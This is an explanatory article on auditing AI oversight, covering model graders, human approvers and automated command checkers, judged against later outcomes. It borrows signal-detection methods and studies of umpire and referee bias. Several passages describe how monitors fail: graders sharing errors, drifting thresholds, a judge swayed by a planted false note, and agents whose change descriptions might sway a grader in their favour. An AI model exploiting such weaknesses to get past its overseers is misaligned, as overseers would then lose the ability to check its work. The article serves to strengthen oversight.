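# Auditing AI oversight decisions against later outcomes

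## What an outcome audit measures

An outcome audit of AI oversight compares decisions about an AI system's work with what happened afterwards. Developers rely on such decisions to settle whether an agent may run a command or whether a new model is safe to release, usually before anyone knows the consequences. The audit uses the same method as sports researchers who check umpires' and referees' calls later against pitch-tracking data and video replay.

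An overseer is any person or model that decides whether an AI output, action or release is acceptable. Human raters score outputs or approve an agent's actions one at a time. Red-teamers attack a system before release to learn how it fails, and judge whether the failures are serious enough to hold back the release. Model graders, which researchers often call large language model (LLM) judges, score or approve the work of other AI models.

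Much AI oversight happens quickly and in bulk. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people using the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. Nobody knows at the moment of approval which of these decisions are mistakes. Delayed ground truth is evidence that arrives later and shows whether a decision was right, such as a crash that engineers trace to an approved change.

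### Why agreement cannot stand in for outcomes

Outcomes take time to appear, so people tend to check overseers against each other instead. Graders must make their mistakes independently for ten approvals of the same answer to be good evidence that it is safe.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of ten model graders were correlated on 1,133 pairs of responses with trusted answers. The graders were five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. The correlation between two graders' errors averaged 0.206. A panel of n graders with an average error correlation of ρ provides as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders, so these ten were equivalent to 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5.

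More capable graders shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, only about a percentage point more often than one of them alone.

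*Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that adding judges does not correct an error they all share, such as a common preference, because averaging removes only noise that is independent from judge to judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives a small example. On 50 items, all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician in judging whether an answer expressed enough uncertainty.

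*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had people and models score legal analyses for comprehensiveness. The three model graders agreed with one another much more than the three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each grader's scores followed the human average only weakly, but the humans disagreed so much that their average was also unreliable, so this comparison can't show who was right. The court's actual rulings are a more reliable reference. Comprehensiveness had almost no relation to whether an analysis had predicted the ruling correctly (a correlation of 0.08), so the score would have been a poor stand-in for correctness however well the graders agreed.

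An overseer's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model grader with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with three experts' ratings and 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so both panels would have counted as sound references under the usual correction for noisy raters.

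### Bias, noise and drift

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land systematically off target, which illustrates bias. In oversight, bias is error that leans in one direction, either overall or in cases that share a feature that should not matter, such as which of two answers a grader reads first. Noise is scatter or, as Sibony defined it for McKinsey Quarterly, "unwanted variability in professional judgments".

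Auditors can measure noise, or how much judgments of the same case vary, without knowing any outcomes. *Decision System Engineering* cites an insurance company where the median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55%, when executives had expected 10%. Bias is how far judgments are from the correct answer on average, so auditors can't measure it without knowing that answer, which is the main reason to wait for outcomes.

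Drift is a change over time in how an overseer judges the same kind of case. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that drift can occur within a single coding session. Each tester encountered one planted dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

### The running example

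In an invented example, a company's coding agents submit 10,000 changes a month to its software, and a model grader approves or blocks each one. The grader blocks 1,000 changes, including 330 of the 600 faulty ones, and approves the other 9,000, including the remaining 270 faulty ones. The company learns of faults in approved changes within 90 days. This is its outcome window, the time it allows for a fault to appear before it counts a change as clean.

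| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 330 (catches) | 670 (false alarms) | 1,000 |
| Approved | 270 (misses) | 8,730 (correct approvals) | 9,000 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

A miss is a bad case that the overseer let through, and a false alarm is a good case that it blocked or flagged. Two rates follow from the columns:

- Catch rate = 330 / 600 = 55%. Doctors call this the sensitivity of a test.
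- False-alarm rate = 670 / 9,400 = 7.1%.

The false-alarm rate is a share of the sound changes, so it makes the problem look smaller than it would to the company's engineers, who would judge it by the blocks. Of the 1,000 blocks, 670 are wrong, or about two in three.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is (330 + 8,730) / 10,000, or 90.6%. A grader that approved every change would score higher, at 94%, because only 6% of the changes are faulty.

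These rates also depend on the mix of cases. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated command checker with synthetic attacks, the miss rate after repairs was 7%, and Anthropic warned readers not to treat this as the miss rate on real traffic.

### Threshold and discrimination

A grader with a 55% catch rate could be poor at spotting faults, or good at spotting them but reluctant to block changes. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each change gives the grader some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the grader blocks any change whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Faulty changes give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups is called discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and it does not depend on the threshold.

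Both come out of the two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, with H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, a smaller one gives a negative number and a larger one a positive number. For the grader, z(0.55) is 0.126 and z(0.071) is −1.466. So:

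d′ = 0.126 + 1.466 = 1.59

c = −(0.126 − 1.466) / 2 = 0.67

On the two bell curves, only 7.1% of sound changes fall above the line, so the line is 1.466 standard deviations above the average sound change. Slightly more than half of the faulty changes fall above the line, so it is 0.126 standard deviations below the average faulty change. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the averages, 1.59. c is the line's distance from the neutral point, which is halfway between the averages. A positive c means a lean towards approving changes, and a negative c means a lean towards blocking them.

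A d′ of 0 would mean that the grader could not tell faulty changes from sound ones at all. At 1.59, the grader would pick out the faulty change about 87% of the time when shown one faulty and one sound change.

Now suppose a rival grader has the same d′ of 1.59 but a threshold of −0.67. The company tries both on 500 faulty and 500 sound changes. The first grader misses 225 faults and raises 36 false alarms, while the rival misses 36 faults and raises 225 false alarms. Each makes 261 errors, for an accuracy of 73.9%, so they would tie on a leaderboard. On the company's real traffic, the rival would miss only 43 faults a month, compared with the first grader's 270, but it would block 4,230 sound changes.

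The reverse also happens, with accuracy moving while discrimination holds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five model graders accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's stated requirements. They varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about its own checking. As these accounts grew longer, pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, which looks like a loss of skill. But the graders still caught 99–100% of the errors, and d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. What changed was false alarms, up from 39% to 60%, as c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. (With catch rates this close to 100%, d′ depends heavily on the standard correction for extreme rates, so the rise in false alarms is the firmer finding.)

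Thresholds seem easy to move. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the type of system prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in threshold that other factors didn't explain, but only 8% of the equivalent variation in discrimination.

Threshold and discrimination problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change of threshold, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from good ones. An auditor cannot tell from a catch rate alone which problem an overseer has. Across all of Anthropic's sessions, the human testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands and the automated checker caught 89%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either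 on the same prompts, so the gap could reflect threshold, discrimination or both.

Where the line should go depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Among the company's changes that fall at the grader's line, there are about 5.4 sound ones for every faulty one. (The faulty curve is 2.9 times as high as the sound curve at that point, but sound changes are 15.7 times as common.) Lowering the line a little would therefore add about 5.4 false alarms for each extra fault caught, which is justified only if a miss does more than 5.4 times the harm of a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues made this kind of choice openly for OpenAI's code reviewer. They accepted somewhat fewer detected faults in exchange for fewer spurious comments, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. They preferred the opposite setting for the checks that score code during training.

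This arithmetic assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If they do not, d′ will shift whenever the threshold does. An auditor cannot test the assumption from approve-or-block decisions alone, but can test it if the grader also rates its suspicion on a scale.

### Pitches and code changes

Baseball is about as favourable a setting for an audit as there is. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a ball or a strike according to whether it crossed the strike zone, and cameras record where it went. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, had locations for 4,114,256 such pitches from 2015 to 2026. The location is available almost at once, and the cameras measure it the same way whatever the umpire calls, so an audit can fill in all four cells of the table.

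Researchers can see an umpire's threshold and discrimination directly by plotting the chance of a strike call against the pitch's distance from the edge of the zone. The threshold is the point where the chance passes 50%, and the steepness of the curve shows how sharply the umpire applies it. In 2026 the league changed both its definition of the zone and the plane at which it reports a pitch's position, so Lee and colleagues had to recompute the paths of all the earlier pitches before they could compare seasons.

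Auditing is much harder for the company with the model grader. Its outcomes arrive late, and after 90 days it may be running a different grader. The outcomes are also open to dispute, since two engineers can disagree over whether some behaviour is a fault, much as Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers disagreed over summaries. A real auditor would also be missing half the table. We can fill in the 330 and 670 in the top row only because the example is invented. In a real audit, the 1,000 blocked changes would never have run, so there would be no crashes to count.

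An oversight decision can also change the outcome that the auditor wants to measure. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. A separate model reviewed 720 of them and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Nobody will find out what the 7 original actions would have done. Similarly, code authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's code reviewer, so in those cases the code that runs is not the code that the reviewer judged.

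## What audits of umpires and referees found

In 2006 the broadcasting company Sportvision began offering PITCHf/x, a system of ballpark cameras that records the full path of each pitch (*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing*, 2017). By 2008 the system was in every major league park.

*Challenge or Pass?* (2026) uses tracking data to check every call against the batter's own strike zone, including calls no player disputed. A called strike is wrong if the ball missed the zone entirely, and a called ball is wrong if any part of the ball crossed it. Each pitch also gets a signed distance from the edge of the zone, which separates large errors from small ones.

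The camera data used to check umpires' calls also contain errors. According to Boston University, the cameras are claimed to be accurate to within an inch, about a third of the width of a ball. Operators used to mark the top and bottom of each batter's zone by hand, and *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* (Tainsky, Mills and Winfree, 2012) found that those marks were often inaccurate.

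The number of errors an audit finds also depends on the exact rule it applies. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, studied South Korea's top league, which handed all its ball-strike calls to a machine in 2024. When they counted a strike if any part of the ball touched the zone, their reconstruction matched 98.6% of the machine's calls. When they required the whole ball to be inside, it matched only 93.0%. An auditor who used the second rule would have counted 7% of the machine's calls as errors, though nearly all of them were correct under the league's own rule.

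### Holding the pitch constant

If umpires call more strikes for one group of pitchers than for another, they may be favouring that group, or the group may throw more strikes. The company with the model grader has the same problem. Suppose half of its 10,000 monthly changes come from agents built on the same model as the grader, and half from agents built on a different model. The grader blocks 452 changes from the first half (9.0%) and 548 from the second (11.0%). It may be favouring agents built on its own model, or those agents may submit fewer changes that should be blocked.

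| | Same model as grader | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes blocked | 110 of 200 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
| Sound changes blocked | 342 of 4,800 (7.1%) | 328 of 4,600 (7.1%) |
| All changes blocked | 452 of 5,000 (9.0%) | 548 of 5,000 (11.0%) |

Once the company knows which changes were faulty, the favouritism disappears. The second group of agents just wrote twice as many faulty changes.

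In baseball, researchers make this comparison with a regression on pitch location. A simple version is:

chance of a strike = f(x, z) + βM + pitcher + umpire

x and z are the pitch's horizontal position and height, and f(x, z) is the usual chance of a strike call at that spot. M is 1 when the feature that should not matter is present and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are fixed effects, meaning a separate constant for each pitcher and each umpire, because some pitchers get more strikes than others and some umpires call more. β is how much the feature changes the chance of a strike call for a pitch at the same spot.

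Cho and Lee estimated f by dividing the area around the plate into bins 3 cm wide and 2% as tall as the batter. They kept only pitches within 5.5 cm of the edge of the strike zone, where an umpire could plausibly call either a ball or a strike.

The count, the tally of balls and strikes during a batter's turn, should not affect how an umpire calls a pitch. Three strikes put the batter out and four balls let them walk to first base, but the tally doesn't change where a pitch crosses the plate. Lee and colleagues cite work by Green and Daniels documenting that umpires' strike zones vary with the count. Cho and Lee found that umpires in Korea in 2022 and 2023 were 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a borderline pitch a strike when the batter was well ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter had two strikes.

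Umpires could have a sensible reason for this. Pitchers change where they aim depending on the count, so an umpire who is unsure where a ball went can improve the guess by considering what pitchers usually throw on that count. The umpire might be right more often, but two batters would still get different calls on the same pitch. Before running the regression, an auditor should decide whether to treat that as bias.

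Cho and Lee could also test their method on the Korean machine's calls. Those calls depend only on location, so if the regression had shown an effect of the count, the regression would have been wrong. Their estimate of the effect fell to 0.7 points when the batter was ahead and 0.2 points with two strikes.

Catchers can also influence an umpire by framing, which means receiving the ball so that a borderline pitch looks like a strike. Cho and Lee estimated each catcher's effect on calls twice, from alternating games of the same season. Under human umpires the two estimates agreed well (correlations of 0.60–0.81), so the differences between catchers were mostly real. The estimates no longer agreed when the machine made the calls. The company could run the same test on its coding agents. If some agents' change descriptions bias the grader in their favour, those agents should get more faulty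 changes approved than other agents do in both halves of the month's cases.

### Status, sequence and attention

Kim and King (2014), in *Seeing Stars*, asked whether umpires favour high-status players. They used more than 700,000 pitches from 2008 and 2009, and umpires had wrongly called about 14% of those at which the batter didn't swing, according to Scientific American's *Umpires Show Bias for Stars and Strikes*. Kim and King analysed strikes called as balls separately from balls called as strikes, and found that both kinds of error favoured higher-status players, according to Snowdon (2021) in *Would "Robot Umpires" Reduce Discrimination?*. Separating the errors is a good idea for any audit, because a favoured pitcher benefits from one kind and a favoured batter from the other, so a single error rate could hide both biases.

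Cho and Lee found a smaller advantage for star batters, whose borderline pitches were called strikes 1.5 points less often. This result was less robust than their result for the count. It lost statistical significance when they widened the location bins from 3 cm to 6 cm, and when they restricted "star" to the top 10% of batters instead of the top 20%. A wider bin can hold pitches that are easy to tell apart, so it controls less well for location.

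Umpires may also react to their own previous call. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that umpires, asylum judges and loan officers all tended to decide the opposite way from their last decision. The likely reason is that people expect chance to alternate more than it does. The researchers' 2015 slides show 21 coin flips as people might imagine them, with no run longer than two, next to a real sequence that has a run of five heads and another of five tails. An asylum judge who has just granted several cases in a row may feel that a refusal is due.

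The effect was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers and where incentives for accuracy were weaker. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker because it follows a strong one. In baseball, an auditor also has to hold the count and the pitch's location constant, because each call changes the count and pitchers adjust their pitches to it. The test is easier in code review if changes arrive in no particular order, because an unbiased reviewer should then block the same share of changes after a block as after an approval. Human reviewers and models that read changes in a batch can react to the previous change, but a grader that judges each change in a fresh session can't.

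Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, examined whether umpires run short of attention. They found that umpires put more effort into higher-stakes calls and that effort on earlier calls led to more errors later, although the break between innings seemed to restore their attention. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and King's finding that umpires were least accurate in the ninth inning of close games. Tiredness at the end of a game might outweigh the extra effort, but neither study shows whether it does. An audit of human reviewers should at least record how long each person has worked since their last break, particularly because Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

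### The dispute over race

Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) asked in *Strike Three* whether umpires call more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. The 2007 working version covers 1.13 million called pitches from the 2004–2006 seasons. Most parks had no tracking cameras yet, so the main regression leaves out pitch location. It relies on the league's umpire rotation, which paired umpires with starting pitchers more or less at random, and on fixed effects for umpires, pitchers and batters.

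Overall, pitchers of the same race as the umpire were 0.27 percentage points more likely to get a strike call, compared with a base rate of about 32%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight (p = 0.12), so the result would not normally be considered statistically significant.

The researchers then compared calls made under more and less scrutiny. The league had installed QuesTec, a system for monitoring umpires, in 11 of its 30 parks, and it considered umpires substandard if they disagreed with QuesTec on more than 10% of calls. The same-race advantage was 0.63 points in parks without QuesTec (p = 0.015). In parks with it, the estimate was −0.35 points, which was not statistically different from zero. The advantage also appeared at poorly attended games and on pitches that could not end the batter's turn, but not at well-attended games or on pitches that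 could end it.

The published version added two seasons, for a total of more than 3.5 million pitches. Michael Wenz, reviewing the debate for Baseball Prospectus, gives the paper's main estimates as an advantage of 0.59 points without QuesTec and a reduction of 1.07 points where QuesTec was present. Even without monitoring, the advantage affects less than one pitch per team per game.

Tainsky and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding with 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008. They too found a same-race advantage without fixed effects, but it disappeared when they added fixed effects. They concluded that pitchers who throw a lot of strikes probably happened to match their umpires' race more often.

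Most of the remaining disagreement came from how many constants each model gave a pitcher. Tainsky and colleagues used one, which assumes that a pitcher's usual strike rate is the same in parks with and without QuesTec. Parsons and colleagues used two, one for each type of park. When Tainsky and colleagues also used two, the effect of QuesTec on the same-race advantage became significant. QuesTec parks had higher strike rates overall, and one constant per pitcher is too few if some pitchers adapted to the cameras more than others did. Both choices are defensible, but a conclusion about racial discrimination should not depend on which one is used.

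Some of the key groups were also small, even though the data covered millions of pitches. By Tainsky and colleagues' count, Black umpires made only about 2,550 calls on Black pitchers between 2004 and 2008. A strike rate estimated from that many pitches has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the effect both teams were looking for. Only about a dozen umpires in the data were Black or Hispanic, and the two teams classified some of them differently. One of them, Laz Diaz, made about a tenth of all calls by minority umpires.

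Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, showed that the result depended heavily on a few minority umpires. He approximately reproduced the result for poorly attended games, with an advantage of 0.76 points (p = 0.04). When he removed one minority umpire, the result was no longer significant, and when he removed three, the bias almost vanished. This also weakens the argument that three separate measures of scrutiny gave results in the same direction, because each measure divides up calls by the same small group of umpires, and one unusual umpire could affect all three.

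Birnbaum also objected that the regression uses one number for same-race bias, which assumes that white, Black and Hispanic umpires all favour their own group equally. Under that assumption, bias changed 2,891 calls in his data, mostly to the benefit of white pitchers. But he could also remove the bias from the table by changing only 106 calls, all by minority umpires, and in that case minority pitchers had benefited. He still thought there was some evidence of bias, but because the data fit both accounts, he didn't think it was enough to say how much bias there was or which umpires were biased.

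Wenz reports that a third team, Hamrick and Rasp, studied more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010 and found no significant link between same-race calls and scrutiny. I would therefore treat the original result as a reasonable hypothesis that later work has not confirmed.

To audit AI oversight, the company should first copy Birnbaum's check by dropping each overseer in turn and seeing whether the result holds. It should also run every defensible version of the regression and report the whole range of results. If it wants to know whether graders in general favour code from their own model, it should base its sample size on the number of graders, because 10,000 decisions by one grader are evidence about only that grader.

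### Basketball fouls

Price and Wolfers (2010), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, had no record of which calls were correct. Cameras can't determine whether contact between basketball players was a foul as they can determine where a pitch went, and box scores leave out the fouls that referees missed. Price and Wolfers instead relied on the fact that the league assigned referees independently of the players' race. Over a season the same player meets crews with different racial make-ups, so a consistent difference in fouls between crews must come from the crew or from how players behave in front of it.

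Snowdon reports on a study of games from 1991 to 2004, which found that officials called up to 4% fewer fouls against players of their own race. Those players also scored up to 2.5% more points.

This design can show that two groups of referees treat players differently, but not which group applies the rules more accurately. If white crews call more fouls on Black players than Black crews do, the white crews may be too harsh or the Black crews too lenient. Tainsky and colleagues make the same point about their own comparisons of umpires.

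This design is still useful when outcomes are slow to arrive. The company could randomly assign changes to two different graders and compare how often each blocks code from each type of agent. It would have results within days instead of after 90 days, but would still need the outcomes to learn which grader was right.

### Why bias can survive better accuracy

FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* found that umpires got a record 92.83% of calls right in 2025. They have set a new record every year since tracking began except 2024. Between 2008 and 2025, their accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on pitches inside the zone and by 7 on pitches outside it.

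Some of the recent improvement seems to come from a change in umpires' threshold for calling a strike. About 68% of umpires' calls are on pitches outside the zone, so an unsure umpire will be right more often by calling a ball. Since about 2021 umpires have been calling more balls, and their accuracy on pitches inside the zone has fallen for four seasons in a row. It fell by 1.7 points in 2025, when the league reduced the margin for error it allows when grading them. Total accuracy still rose because most calls are on pitches outside the zone.

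Overall accuracy can also mislead when umpires judge different mixes of pitches. In 2025, minor league umpires scored 93.1% and major league umpires 92.8%, though players' challenges had corrected some of the minor league calls. But major league umpires were more accurate both on pitches near the edge of the zone (82.2% against 81.6%) and on all other pitches (99.73% against 99.71%). Minor league umpires scored higher overall only because their pitchers threw fewer pitches near the edge. A company that compares two graders on different batches of code could likewise rank the less accurate grader higher because its batch was easier.

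Snowdon used 3.38 million pitches in or near the strike zone from 2008 to 2020 to test whether racial bias had faded as accuracy improved. With other factors held constant, the chance that an umpire would miss a strike fell by about 15 percentage points over the period. The same-race effects were about 0.2–0.3 points and did not shrink overall. Eliminating them would have raised overall accuracy by at most about 0.3 points, so we can learn almost nothing about them from a rise in overall accuracy.

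Snowdon's estimates are not strong evidence of racial bias, however. The regression controls for distance from the edge of the zone but has no fixed effects for individual pitchers or umpires, and Tainsky and colleagues found that a similar effect disappeared when they added them. Mills, one of Tainsky's co-authors, wrote in a comment on Wenz's review that he also found no significant same-race effect in unpublished models that included pitch location. Neither analysis can test the original claim about unwatched umpires, because the cameras that record pitch locations also let anyone check the calls.

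Korean umpires agreed with the machine's rule on more than 91% of calls in 2022 and 2023, but the count of balls and strikes still biased their borderline calls by 6–7 points. If the count helps umpires guess where a pitch went, grading them on accuracy rewards them for using it. A model grader could similarly become more accurate by blocking more changes from agents with a poor record, but it would then block some sound changes that it would have approved from another agent.

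## Recording decisions and choosing what counts as the truth

An audit needs a record of what each overseer decided and a trusted way to tell later whether the decision was right. The company has to make the record before any outcome is known, because once people or models know the result, they can't reliably reconstruct what they would have thought without it.

### The decision log

A decision log holds one entry per decision, written at the time and locked against later edits. In the running example, the entry for one approved change might read:

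| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the grader saw | Exact copy of the change, its description and the test results |
| Score and stated confidence | Suspicion 3 out of 10; 8% chance of a fault |
| Grader | Model version and system prompt |
| Rubric | Version 4 |
| Action | Approved, 3 March, 14:02 |
| Chance of being checked | 5% |

An auditor needs the suspicion score to check the bell-curve assumption behind d′. The auditor can also test the stated confidence, since about 8% of the changes that the grader gave an 8% chance of a fault should turn out faulty. The entry should include the system prompt because a new prompt can move a grader's threshold even if the model stays the same. The last field is the inclusion probability, which is the known chance that someone will pick this case for closer checking. The auditor needs it to weight the checked cases so that they represent the rest.

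The log should also keep the original decision separate from any later change to it. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge ball and strike calls, and its pitch data now give the ruling after any challenge. Players had 4,525 calls overturned by 24 August, and these umpiring errors look like correct calls in the data. Lee and colleagues had to reverse the overturned rulings to recover the umpires' original calls. The company would have the same problem if its records showed only whether a change went in, because an engineer can override the grader.

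Asking overseers afterwards what they thought is a poor substitute for a log. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) describes a study in which people estimated the chances of events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered higher estimates than they had actually given for the events they believed had happened.

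Re-running a model on old cases has a similar flaw, because the model may already know the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes asking a model, with no documents to read, which way Amazon's capital spending went in the third quarter of 2020. The model gave a probability of about 97% to the correct answer, that it rose. A model that can search the web may also find the outcome online. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates that about 1.65% of the search results in its tests on past questions leaked later information, although the leaks did not materially change the system's measured accuracy. Similarly, a grader that re-judges last year's code could find the later fix in the company's repository.

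### The outcome window and the analysis plan

Before looking at any outcomes, the company should write down which events count as a fault, who settles disputes and how long each change has to show a fault. The company gives every change 90 days, so it should not score a change approved on 31 March until 29 June. If it counted March's faults at the end of April, the latest changes would have had only 30 days to show a fault, and the most recent month would tend to look like the grader's best.

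The analysis plan should also specify the main measures, the groups to compare and the cases to leave out. Part of the dispute over umpires and race was about whether each pitcher should have one constant in the regression or two. Committing to a choice in advance prevents analysts from picking whichever one gives the more interesting answer, though it doesn't show which choice is right.

For an experiment on AI agents reported in *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) froze a package of 74 files, including the plan, the prompts and the analysis code, deposited it publicly and recorded a timestamp in the Bitcoin ledger. The program that ran the experiment would not call any model until it had checked that the files were unchanged. Nakayashiki departed from the plan once, by producing the results tables before doing the independent recalculation that the plan required. Nakayashiki disclosed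 this and regenerated the tables after the recalculation, which agreed with the original results. A company could get most of the benefit of these precautions by giving a dated copy of its plan to someone outside the team that built the grader.

### Ranking outcomes by strength

The strongest outcomes are observed events, such as an engineer reverting a faulty change or a forecast coming true or failing by its date. They can take months to arrive, but they depend least on anyone's opinion of the overseer. Their error rate varies with how well the company looks for problems, and the auditor has to estimate it for each kind of event. Errors usually occur because nobody finds a fault, so the auditor counts a bad change as clean. An event can also have an unrelated cause, as when an engineer reverts a sound change because the company has dropped the feature.

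Review by experts with more time and information is the next best source of truth. It takes days or weeks, mostly spent waiting for the experts, and it can cover cases that no later event will settle. Its error rate is hard to state because there is often nothing better to compare the experts with, but their disagreements give some idea of it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 errors by medical AI systems. Their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16, where 0 is chance, so one expert's answer to a question like that is weak evidence.

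Knowing the outcome typically biases expert reviewers' judgement of a decision. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthesiologists 21 cases of patient injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

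The weakest outcome to audit against is a second opinion of the same kind, such as another model grader reading the same change. It takes seconds or minutes and costs little, but it adds no new information about what happened. In the clinical audit, a model judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. Agreement between the judge and the physicians was 0.21 on the same kind of scale. These figures imply that the two gave the same answer on about 60% of decisions, and that physicians would have rejected about two-thirds of the judge's warnings.

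Second opinions also tend to repeat the first overseer's mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues' graders did, and the problem gets worse if the second judge can see the first verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge that had to check whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The judge could inspect the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. After reading a false note from a supposed expert, it still failed the run, and its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.70.

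An auditor should record which kind of outcome settled each case and report the kinds separately. Otherwise a grader could seem to improve one month just because the company replaced some expert reviews with cheaper second opinions.

### Faults that never surface

Suppose only 80% of the faults in approved changes surface within 90 days. The grader approved 270 faulty changes, but the company finds only 216 of them and counts the other 54 as clean. It therefore measures a fault rate of 2.4% among approved changes, when the true rate is 3.0%.

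Every measure based on that count then overstates the grader's performance. Suppose the company somehow also knew about the 330 faulty changes that the grader blocked. It would calculate a catch rate of 330 / 546, or 60.4%, instead of 55%, and a d′ of 1.73 instead of 1.59. The grader would seem better at telling faulty changes from sound ones only because some of its misses had not been found.

If the company knows the 80% figure, it can calculate the true count as 216 / 0.8 = 270. To estimate the figure, it could follow an older batch of changes for a year or more and see what share of the faults had surfaced by day 90. This would still miss faults that never surface, so the estimated percentage is more likely to be too high than too low. The count is also sensitive to this percentage, since 90% would imply 240 misses and 70% would imply 309.

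False reports of faults can matter more than their rate suggests, because there are so many sound changes. Suppose engineers also revert 1% of the 8,730 sound approved changes for unrelated reasons, and the company counts each of these as a fault. That adds about 87, for a total of 303, and nearly three in ten of the apparent faults are not faults. With s for the share of real faults that surface and f for the share of sound changes wrongly counted as faulty, the correction is:

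true faults = (observed faults − f × approved changes) / (s − f)

Here the formula gives (303 − 90) / 0.79, or 270 again. It assumes that both rates are the same for every group the company compares. If one team's software has better monitoring, more of its faults will be found, and a grader that approves that team's code will look worse than an equally accurate grader that approves unmonitored code.

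### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Even an accurately recorded outcome can mislead someone judging a single decision because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff had students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some estimated the chances of four possible endings. Others made the same estimates after reading that one of the four had happened, which was usually false. Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%.

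In all 24 such comparisons, telling people an outcome raised their estimate of its probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students told that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. An engineer who knows that a change crashed the payment system may likewise find the warning signs in the code obvious.

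FORRT, a group that tracks replications, lists one successful replication of the result, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The bias probably exists, but the 1975 estimates of its size are a rough guide at best.

Outcome bias is a separate problem. People rate a decision as worse when it ends badly, even if they know exactly how risky it was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so the ending gave the students no new information about it. Seven of the eight students who were asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven also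 showed the bias.

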